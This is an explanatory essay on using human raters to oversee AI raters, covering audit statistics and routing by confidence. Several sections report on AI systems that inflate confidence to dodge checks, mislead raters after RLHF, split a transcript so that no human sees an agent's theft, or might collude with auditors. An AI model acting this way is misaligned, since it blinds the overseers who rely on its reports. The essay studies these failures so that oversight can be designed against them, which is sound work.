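Weighting corrects the bias for any set of known chances, so the designer can choose the chances that give the most precise estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, worked out how to do this with help from a model's predictions. Their estimate of an average is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) · ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where fᵢ is the model's prediction for item i, yᵢ is the human answer, πᵢ is the chance of review, and ξᵢ is 1 if a human reviewed the item and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from the predictions and corrects them with the weighted human answers.

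If the AI reports 0.97 confidence for each of the 9,000 high-confidence items, that implies 270 errors overall and 13.5 among the 450 audited items. Raters find only 9. The gap of −4.5, weighted by 20, is −90, which corrects the estimate to 270 − 90 = 180 and removes the effect of the AI's mistaken confidence. Plain weighting gives the same answer here because every item has the same prediction. When predictions vary and track the real errors, the corrections are smaller and the estimate is more precise.

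Zrnic and Candès show that the best chance of review is proportional to the typical gap between the prediction and the human answer. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability p is predicted well, that gap is √(p(1 − p)). The gap is 0.46 for the low-confidence items, 30% of which are errors, and 0.14 for the others, 2% of which are errors. A low-confidence item should therefore be about 3.3 times as likely to get a review, but the routing scheme makes it 20 times as likely.

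| Use of 1,450 reviews | Low-confidence | High-confidence | Errors found | 95% margin on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing with a 5% audit | 1,000 | 450 | 309 | ±1.1 points |
| Random draw | 145 | 1,305 | 70 | ±1.0 points |
| Best for the estimate | 387 | 1,063 | 137 | ±0.8 points |

Routing finds by far the most errors, but its estimate of the error rate is the least precise, slightly worse than a random draw's. Finding errors and measuring how common they are both take time from the same limited pool of rater hours, so a designer who needs a precise error rate needs a larger audit.

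In tests on real data, Zrnic and Candès compared their method with two that drew people or items at random. Only the second of these used the model's predictions. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, their method needed over 85% fewer answers than the first and about 25% fewer than the second. Most of the 85% saving came from using the predictions, not from choosing whom to ask. Choosing mattered more in a study of age and income, where it saved over 60% by itself.

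Choosing items by uncertainty can also do worse than drawing them at random, as happened with a model trained on only ten examples until the researchers let the model learn from new answers. An item that the model wrongly considers safe may have a 0.1% chance of review, and if a reviewer does check it and finds an error, that error counts 1,000 times. The researchers' remedy is to mix in some random selection. If half of each item's chance comes from a uniform rate of 14.5%, no item's chance falls below 7.25%, and none counts more than about 14 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) sets the mix according to how good the uncertainty scores are, and guarantees that the estimate is never worse than with uniform sampling.

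Language models can supply the uncertainty by stating how confident they are. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4o in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, using texts about politeness, global warming and politics. They trained a second model to predict GPT-4o's errors from its stated confidence. When they combined GPT-4o's labels with 500 human labels on items chosen by confidence, the estimates were as precise as if they had used 30% to 319% more human labels and no GPT-4o labels. Without choosing items by confidence, the effect of adding GPT-4o's labels ranged from the equivalent of 17% fewer human labels to 61% more.

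Relying on GPT-4o alone was much worse. On the global-warming task, its 90% confidence intervals never contained the right value and the estimated effect was in the wrong direction, even though this was the task on which GPT-4o agreed best with people. Good overall agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI rater will give good estimates.

A scheme that covers several kinds of items also has to divide its labels among them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a rule that makes the number of labels for each kind proportional to

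√(w · A / c)

where w is its importance, c is the cost of a label, and A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions can't explain. If medical sentences matter 20 times as much as sports sentences and are otherwise similar, they should get about 4.5 times as many labels. Nobody knows A in advance, so the program estimates it as labels arrive and gives extra labels to kinds whose estimates are still uncertain.

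In simulations, the program matched the precision of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey of 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%, and below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split was more precise. With few labels, the first answers to a yes-or-no question may happen to agree, so the program treats the question as easy and gives it too few labels while its estimate is still poor. An audit of 450 items spread over 20 subjects has fewer than 24 labels per subject, so an equal split is probably safer unless the stakes differ widely.

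### What the queue does to raters

All these calculations treat a rater's accuracy as fixed, but it can depend on what else is in the queue. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, as happens in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew how rare they were.

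Majority voting made this worse. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, a majority vote of seven people is even more likely to miss it. Extra votes help only when each person is right more than half the time, and they help less when people tend to make the same mistakes.

Routing changes how often raters encounter mistakes. In the batch of 10,000, raters who check the AI's verdicts would find an error in 30% of the low-confidence items but only 2% of the audited ones. (If raters don't see the verdicts, the share of false sentences matters instead.) People miss the most errors when errors are rare, as they would be in a separate audit queue. If raters found 9 errors there but missed half, the true number would be 18, and the AI's error rate would be 6.6% instead of 4.8%. Mixing the audit into the main queue helps, because raters then encounter an error in about 21% of items.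 For the same reason, a test of raters' accuracy should use the mix of items they will see at work.

Epping and colleagues also tested some remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling app. A fifth of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells, and people got feedback on other images mixed in with them. When a fifth of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images did, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

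Asking for probabilities worked better when the researchers corrected them using images with known answers. They corrected each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers, and then corrected the average. Misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, and false alarms were about 3%. When they corrected only the individual probabilities, more than half of the cells went undetected.

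Raters may miss rare errors because they check less often or because they notice less when they do check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) separated these causes for an AI reviewer checking company accounts. The researchers told the reviewer how common errors were. In almost every review, it looked up either all the figures or none, switching near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. It fixed the wrong figure all 20 times a lookup exposed one, so its misses came from not checking. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a designer can look for the same pattern by logging raters' searches and how long they take.

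Fatigue could also lower accuracy, and routing may increase fatigue by removing the easy sentences that give raters a rest. DeepMind's results don't show whether this happens, because the first wave had people rate 42 sentences each in sessions of one or two hours, but the analysis used only each person's first 28. A designer can measure fatigue by shuffling the queue and comparing accuracy early and late in a session. Without shuffling, accuracy might drop only because the harder sentences came last.

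### When nobody has the right answers

Most of these measures need trusted labels, which are expensive. Comparing two schemes requires them only where the schemes' verdicts differ, because where the verdicts match, both schemes are right or both are wrong. In the test for a two-point gain, people rate 180 sentences, and experts need to label only the 70 or so on which the rater and the AI disagree. Measuring either scheme's accuracy also requires experts to check a random sample of the agreements, because raters and the AI make some of the same mistakes.

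The experts should work without seeing the AI's verdict or the evidence it chose, so that the AI can't influence the answer key. Gligorić and colleagues point out that crowdworkers may use language models on their own initiative, so hiring people doesn't guarantee labels made without AI.

Planted errors are a cheaper source of known answers. Suppose raters catch 70% of planted errors and raise false alarms on 1% of items known to be correct. In the audit, they reported errors in 2% of items. The true rate r then satisfies

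0.02 = 0.70r + 0.01(1 − r)

which gives r ≈ 1.4%, or about 130 errors among the 9,000 high-confidence items instead of 180. The correction is fragile, because with a false-alarm rate of 2% the estimate would drop to zero. A second, independent check of every reported error is therefore worth the time. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and planting many of them changes how common errors are in the queue.

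Opinion questions may have no single right answer. In the survey used by Ye and colleagues, people answered the same questions twice, and their answers had an average agreement of 0.817 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's predictions had an agreement of 0.757 with the later answers, which is 0.24 short of perfect agreement but only 0.06 short of people's own consistency. To make the same comparison, a designer can have raters judge some items twice, weeks apart.

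## Preventing the AI from steering attention

A scheme that passes all of these tests can still fail later, because an AI keeps influencing what people look at. It supplies the confidence scores used to sort the items, selects the evidence raters see, and sometimes splits a task into parts and passes only some of them to a human.

This influence can do harm for three reasons. The AI may be honestly mistaken about how reliable it is or which quotations matter. Training may also push it in a harmful direction even if it has no aim of its own. For example, if developers reward an AI rater for verdicts that nobody overturns, and humans check only its low-confidence verdicts, training will favor high confidence. Finally, the AI may deliberately misreport to influence what people check.

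The remedy depends on the reason. Correcting scores on held-out items deals with honest error, but a strategic AI could report honestly on those items and dishonestly on the rest. Researchers have observed some of these problems, while others are still conjecture:

| | Honest error | Training pressure | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Observed | Observed as general overconfidence, conjectured as a way to avoid checks | Observed in a game with stated payoffs |
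| Choice of evidence | Observed in AI-written explanations | Observed in answers that mislead raters, conjectured for quotations | Conjectured |
| Splitting of tasks | Observed | Conjectured | Conjectured |

### Inflated confidence

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices. The model's confidence was stuck at one end of its scale and did not separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5-mini's confidence was about as uninformative on the deception transcripts. Nothing suggests that either model was trying to avoid scrutiny, but using such scores to decide what raters check would leave most mistakes unseen.

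Training with human feedback can make models more overconfident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained with human feedback gave mostly high scores, while earlier versions of the same models spread their scores more widely.

To find out why, the researchers tested reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and then score a model's answers during training. They paired identical answers and attached a random confidence level from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad. A model trained on such scores learns to claim high confidence because doing so raises its score.

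Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, Δ is a running average of these rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer gains 0.8 points if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 points if it scores one point below.

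Both fixes reduced calibration error and kept accuracy about the same. In one test on mathematics problems, retraining the reward model cut calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. But both fixes tie confidence to what the reward model scores highly, which may not be what is true. A persuasive wrong answer would still earn a bonus for high confidence.

These were small models from 2024, but newer work has found a similar effect in training without human feedback. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it only for correct answers. Its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. With so little variation, confidence is of little use for deciding which answers to send to raters.

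Low confidence did not lead to scrutiny in either of these studies. One could reasonably expect training to teach a model to avoid checks if they reduced its reward, but these experiments did not test that.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studies a game in which a user can do a task herself or pay an AI a fee to do it. The AI knows its true chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. If the user hires the AI, she sees whether it succeeded and updates her opinion of it. The AI therefore weighs the fee it can earn now against its reputation.

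The researchers had a language model play the AI and told it how likely it was to succeed, so any false report had to come from the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete.

They then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it. The difference between its average confidence on right and wrong answers also fell from 0.285 to 0.139 inside the game, so its reports became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

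This is good evidence that a model can adjust its confidence to suit an incentive. But the researchers told the model it was in a game where it earned a fee for being hired. An AI rater in an ordinary scheme gets no such instructions, and the experiment doesn't show that it would work out the incentive by itself.

### Persuasive answers and missing evidence

An AI trained on raters' approval can learn to win it without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's work before and after training with human feedback. The model learned to convince people of wrong answers, even though the training was standard and included no reward designed to encourage deception.

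On programming tasks, the AI learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. This is a form of steering attention, because the remaining errors were where raters were less likely to look.

The study examined answers, not evidence that an assistant selects for someone else's answer. An assistant rewarded when raters agree with its verdict could learn to pick quotations that favor that verdict. This is still a conjecture, but a designer can avoid the incentive by rewarding the assistant for raters' accuracy on items with trusted answers, and never for their agreement.

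Leaving information out can help, so an omission doesn't prove that an assistant acted in bad faith. The economists Elliot Lipnowski, Laurent Mathevet and Dong Wei call the problem "attention management". In their 2020 paper, *Optimal Attention Management*, a teacher prepares a student for an exam on which the right answer to each question is true, false or uncertain. The teacher cares only about the student's score, while the student also wants to limit the effort of learning.

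The model codes true as 1, false as −1 and uncertain as 0, and the student loses points equal to the squared distance between his answer and the right one. Telling true from false changes his answer by 2, and telling true from uncertain changes it by 1. Both take the same effort, but because the distance is squared, the second distinction is worth a quarter as much to him.

As paying attention becomes harder, the student therefore drops the finer distinction first. If the teacher gives him everything, he chooses what to ignore and may ignore material that would have improved his score. When paying attention is moderately hard, the teacher does better by withholding some material so that he attends fully to the rest.

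The result holds only when there are more than two possibilities. In this model, if the only question is whether a sentence is accurate, a rational reader always does best with full information. Withholding information can help when the sentence makes several claims and the rater has to decide which to check.

An assistant may have aims other than the rater's accuracy. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) separates the effect a persuader has on what an attentive reader decides from the effect on whether the reader is attentive at all. A long, dull list of sources could lose a rater's attention, even if every source were genuine.

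The problem remains with two assistants, one for each side of the question. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models two senders, one who wants to push a decision upward and one who wants to push it downward. If the reader gives more attention to the first, that sender discloses less often and shares only more extreme material, while the second discloses more often. If developers trained both assistants to persuade, a screen that puts supporting evidence first might therefore change what each one provides.

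### Questions that never reach a human

The subtask experiment by Xu and colleagues is the clearest observed case of an AI hiding what matters. GPT-5-mini asked for help only on the parts it was unsure about, and it turned the transcript of a tutor pushing a malicious link into ten questions about gardening.

The same thing happened with a transcript in which an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini split it into 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks and answered them all itself with high confidence. None of the questions was about suspicious behavior, so no human was asked about it.

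The share of subtasks that went to people varied widely:

| Source | Average subtasks per item | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web-search questions) | 4.9 | 48.6% |
| Web of Lies (an assistant defends false answers) | 8.0 | 12.5% |
| Hidden Agenda (a tutor manipulates a user) | 9.9 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena (an agent has a harmful side task) | 13.3 | 2.3% |

Ten SHADE-Arena transcripts produced only three questions for people, so at least seven transcripts had none. The model was reasonably sure about spreadsheet columns, and its confidence on such questions was unrelated to whether the agent was stealing.

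Xu and colleagues report the effect on deception tasks inconsistently. Their introduction says accuracy changed by zero percentage points, but their detailed results show it falling to zero, from 57% on Hidden Agenda, 17% on SHADE-Arena and 100% on Web of Lies. The detailed results are more credible because the researchers explain them case by case. Each drop is based on only a few transcripts, but accuracy clearly did not rise.

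Raters could override the AI's answers to the other subtasks. This didn't help, probably because correcting an answer about weeds didn't let them object to the tutor. GPT-5-mini also wrote the final answer from the subtask answers.

This looks like an unintentional error. GPT-5-mini was not the AI under suspicion in the transcripts, and it split them by topic because its instructions did not require it to keep the question of deception. But an AI trying to hide something could split transcripts the same way, and the records would look much the same.

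Xu and colleagues propose either stating the task's purpose in the instructions or showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted. As a simpler safeguard, the designer can write one question about the whole item, such as "Is the assistant's behavior suspicious?", and have a human answer it every time. The human's answer should count directly, without passing through the AI's summary. This takes more rater time because people must read the whole conversation, but the original method saved time by not having them do the task.

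AI agents that carry out long tasks make a similar choice at every step. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that when an agent runs a tool or changes a file, it has implicitly decided not to ask a human first. The paper's model weighs the human's time against the harm from a mistake. If a check counts as a loss of 1 and a mistake as a loss of 10, the agent should ask whenever it is more than 10% likely to be wrong. An agent that is 85% likely to be right has an expected loss of 1.5 if it goes ahead, compared with 1 if it asks. An agent that overestimates its accuracy will often go ahead when it should have asked, and people will see only the questions it did ask.

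### Why an honest report may not last

Game theory helps explain when people can trust a report from someone with different interests. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic 1982 model concerns "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and the listener can't check. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, these statements become less informative as the two sides' interests diverge, until they convey no information.

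Suppose an AI's chance of being right on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Raters set their trust to the average of the chances consistent with the AI's report, and the AI does best when that trust is 0.1 higher than its true chance. If raters believed exact numbers, the AI would add 0.1 every time. Raters would learn to subtract it, the AI would add more, and no exact report would stay credible.

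A coarser report can still carry information. Suppose the AI reports "low" when its chance is under 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The rater's trust is then 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". For an AI with a chance of exactly 0.3, a trust of 0.40 is best. This is halfway between the two, so the AI gains nothing by switching labels. If the trust that is best for the AI is only 0.02 above its chance, up to five labels can still carry information. If the gap is 0.25 or more, none of its reports carry information.

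In a rating scheme, people can test the AI's reported confidence by checking some of its answers, but checking doesn't always ensure honesty. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-round game, even though the user sees the result whenever she hires the AI. If she believed every report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the AI could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

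The AI has an even better opportunity to exaggerate its confidence when that confidence determines which items humans rate. A false claim of confidence keeps the item away from raters, so nobody finds out that the verdict was wrong, whereas in the game the user hires the AI and then sees it fail.

Knowing that the AI exaggerates solves only part of the problem. Arghal and colleagues calculated that, with the exaggeration they measured, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. Even if she knew exactly how the AI distorts its reports and responded as well as possible, 71% of that loss would remain, because she can't recover information that the reports no longer contain, as with the flat score in the earlier example.

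### How many audits deter a false report

Random audits give high-confidence reports consequences again. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png made the classic case for random audits in 1989, for reports that are costly to check, such as tax returns and insurance claims. Checking a random share of reports can keep people honest for less than it costs to check them all.

The rate needed follows from a short calculation. Let g be what the AI gains from a false high-confidence report that nobody catches. Humans audit a share a of the high-confidence items and notice a false report with probability d. If they notice, the AI loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. Its expected payoff from the false report is

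(1 − ad) · g − ad · F

The false report no longer pays once this is zero or less, which means

a ≥ g / (d(g + F))

With a penalty of 20 times the gain and a detection chance of 0.7, the audit rate must be at least 1/(0.7 × 21), or 6.8%. Other values give very different rates:

| Penalty | Detection chance 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 56% | 71% | Impossible |
| 5 times the gain | 19% | 24% | 56% |
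| 20 times the gain | 5.3% | 6.8% | 16% |
| 100 times the gain | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.3% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar condition for companies that must follow data-protection rules, and stresses raising the chance of detection over raising the penalty. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models, assuming that audits never miss and that the AI keeps its gain even when caught. Under these assumptions, if the penalty for failing an audit is 20 times the gain, the required audit rate is 5%.

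For an AI, the gain and the penalty are rewards in training. Agarwal and colleagues call a behavior "incentivized" only if the training signal makes it more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Audits can reveal a model's mistakes, but they can't deter the model in this sense if the developer never uses the results to train it. A designer who rents a model from another company usually can't penalize it, except by switching to a different model.

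The required audit rate of 6.8% also assumes that the AI's answer is certainly wrong. Confidence matters most when the answer might be right, but in those cases an audit often finds nothing to punish. Suppose the AI is 61% likely to be right about the algae sentence but reports a confidence of 0.97. An audit can find a mistake only 39% of the time, so the required rate rises to 6.8%/0.39, or about 17%.

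In the batch of 10,000 sentences, about 8,500 are above the threshold. Auditing 6.8% of them takes about 580 ratings, more than a third of the 1,500 that raters have time for. Auditing 17% would take nearly all 1,500 and leave almost none for the doubtful sentences. Audits alone would therefore take too many ratings to deter exaggeration in this scheme, unless the penalty were much larger.

Large penalties also punish honest mistakes, because auditors can't tell them from strategic reports. If 2% of the AI's confident verdicts are wrong by accident, a severe penalty for each one may teach it to report low confidence on everything. Judging confidence over many items is fairer. If an AI reports 0.97 confidence on each of 500 audited sentences, about 15 of its verdicts should be wrong, and 40 mistakes would be hard to explain by chance.

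The detection chance may also be lower than 0.7 on the tasks that matter most. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judging whether statements were deceptive were right 76% of the time with predictions from a model that was about 90% accurate, and 57% of the time with predictions from a poor model. An auditor may therefore need good AI help to detect deception, which would give an AI influence over the audit too. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal policies for auditing agents who cheat, but lists extending its results to noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

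Auditors' motivation can also weaken. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a stronger penalty makes the AI misbehave less, so an auditor finds less and has less reason to audit, and misbehavior can then return. To counter this, Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards of both the AI and an AI auditor during training. In tests with a small coding model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. A designer with human auditors can get some of the same protection by fixing the audit rate in advance and not cutting it after a few months in which audits find no misbehavior.

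### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit can also fail to find a problem simply because the problem is rare. If auditors check n random items and a share e of the items contain errors, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With 200 audits and an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If the error rate is 0.05%, the chance is 10%. These figures assume that auditors catch every error in the items they check. If they catch 70%, the chances fall to 75% and 7%.

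At an error rate of 0.05%, about four of the 8,500 high-confidence sentences would be wrong. That would be harmless in sentences about algae but might not be in sentences about medicine doses. Auditors would need about 6,000 checks, spread over several batches, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at that rate. Those checks would take 240 to 460 rater hours. If 200 audits find no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

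The share of items that humans audit determines how risky a single false report is for the AI, and so how well audits deter misreporting. The chance of discovering a rare problem depends instead on the number of audits. An AI that misreports on only a few important items could escape notice for a long time. Auditing high-stakes items at a higher rate helps, as long as the designer weights the results to correct for the uneven audit rates when estimating the overall error rate.

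A persistent fault is easier to find. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit but 69% over three. The same reasoning applies if an AI rater is consistently wrong about one subject, but not if it makes only one false report.

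The AI must also be unable to predict which items will be audited. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warning signs, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. In a rating scheme, software that the AI can't influence should randomly select items for audit after the AI has committed to its verdict and confidence. Auditors should also search for sources themselves, because selective quotations could mislead them just as they could mislead other raters.

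Adding audits doesn't always improve safety, because reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who increasingly approves requests without reading them as the number of requests grows. In the model, safety is highest when people review only some of the risky actions. Because the result comes from simulation rather than a study of real reviewers, it can't be used to set a daily limit on audits. But it is a reason for the designer to take audit time from other checks instead of adding it to raters' work.

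### Confidence from a separate model

A separate model can supply the confidence score, so the AI rater has no score to inflate. The developer trains this model only to predict whether a verdict is right, and doesn't reward it for keeping items away from people.

Using a separate model for the score removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. If the second model's training data comes only from items the AI rater flagged, it will learn little about the rater's confident mistakes, so it also needs randomly selected audit items.

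Agarwal and colleagues also mention that a model and its auditor might collude, as human supervisors sometimes do with the people they supervise. This is still a conjecture for rating schemes. Using models from different developers probably reduces both risks.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer who controls the training can reward accurate confidence directly. One method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true belief. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

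R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so an honest report gives the highest reward. The first term grows with p, so the model also benefits from giving its best answer. For the algae sentence, with p = 0.61, an honest report earns 0.37 on average and a report of 0.97 earns 0.24.

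Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one still rewards honest confidence, but a deliberately wrong answer can then score higher than an honest attempt. On a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right, its best honest attempt would earn −0.31 on average, while giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting near-zero confidence would earn about 0. With the squared penalty, the honest attempt would earn 0.09 on average, more than the deliberately wrong answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out more general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. In its experiments, rewards that favored overconfidence or underconfidence tended to produce whichever they favored.

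A more serious weakness is that the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny. To pass the threshold of 0.62, the AI can raise its stated confidence in the algae sentence from 0.61 to 0.63, for a penalty of 0.02² = 0.0004. Even if its true confidence in a verdict is 0.50, the penalty for stating 0.63 is only 0.017. If the AI values avoiding a human check at more than that, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, the scoring rule won't prevent it from emptying the human queue. Arghal and colleagues review research on the general problem that scoring rules can fail when the forecaster has an interest in the decision.

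The best solution is to remove the AI's incentive to steer attention. Developers should keep routing from affecting the reward, so that the AI gets the same reward for a verdict whether or not a human checks it. They also need trusted labels for verdicts above the confidence threshold, since a scoring rule can't penalize mistakes that nobody finds. However, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods of calibration training improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

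### Asking the AI to report on itself

Developers can also train a model to admit its faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it had to follow, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

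In one example, a user asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed those numbers after its sentences even though the counts were wrong, then admitted the failure in its confession. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI researchers compare the confession setup to an anonymous tip line where offenders can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep what they gained. They hypothesize that this will produce fully honest confessions.

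Another experiment provides some support. OpenAI trained the model against a weak judge that it could fool. Its main answers became worse while looking better to the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak judge scored them. This was apparently because admitting that it had fooled the judge was easier than inventing a convincing cover story.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model both broke instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all cases, not only those with misbehavior. If the model misbehaved in 30% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 15% of those. OpenAI reported these results itself and calls the work a proof of concept.

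The main objection to using confessions in a rating scheme is that a model can't confess a mistake it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion. An AI rater that relies on a web page without detecting that it is outdated will honestly report that it did nothing wrong. Confessions are more promising for exposing selective use of evidence, since an assistant could list the sources it found but didn't show, although OpenAI did not test this.

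The arrangement also works only while the AI is not penalized for confessing. If raters overturn a verdict after reading a confession, and the developer later trains the AI on overturned verdicts, the AI loses reward for having confessed. Training may then teach it to stop confessing. Developers would have to keep confessions out of the data they use to reward verdicts.

### Letting raters choose what to open

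A designer can also give raters a list of sources and let them choose which to open, so that the AI no longer decides what they read. Raters can then use knowledge the AI lacks, for example to open a report the AI ranked last.

But people with limited attention may choose badly, as the student does in Lipnowski and colleagues' model, and raters who are confidently wrong have little reason to open any of the sources. The AI also still writes the list, so it can steer raters through the order and the short descriptions, and they can't open a source it left out.

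An ordinary search box beside the list reduces the last problem, because raters can then look beyond the AI's selection. To test whether the selection is steering them, the designer can hide it on some randomly chosen items and have raters search for themselves. If their verdicts are more accurate on those items, the selection is doing harm, whatever the reason.
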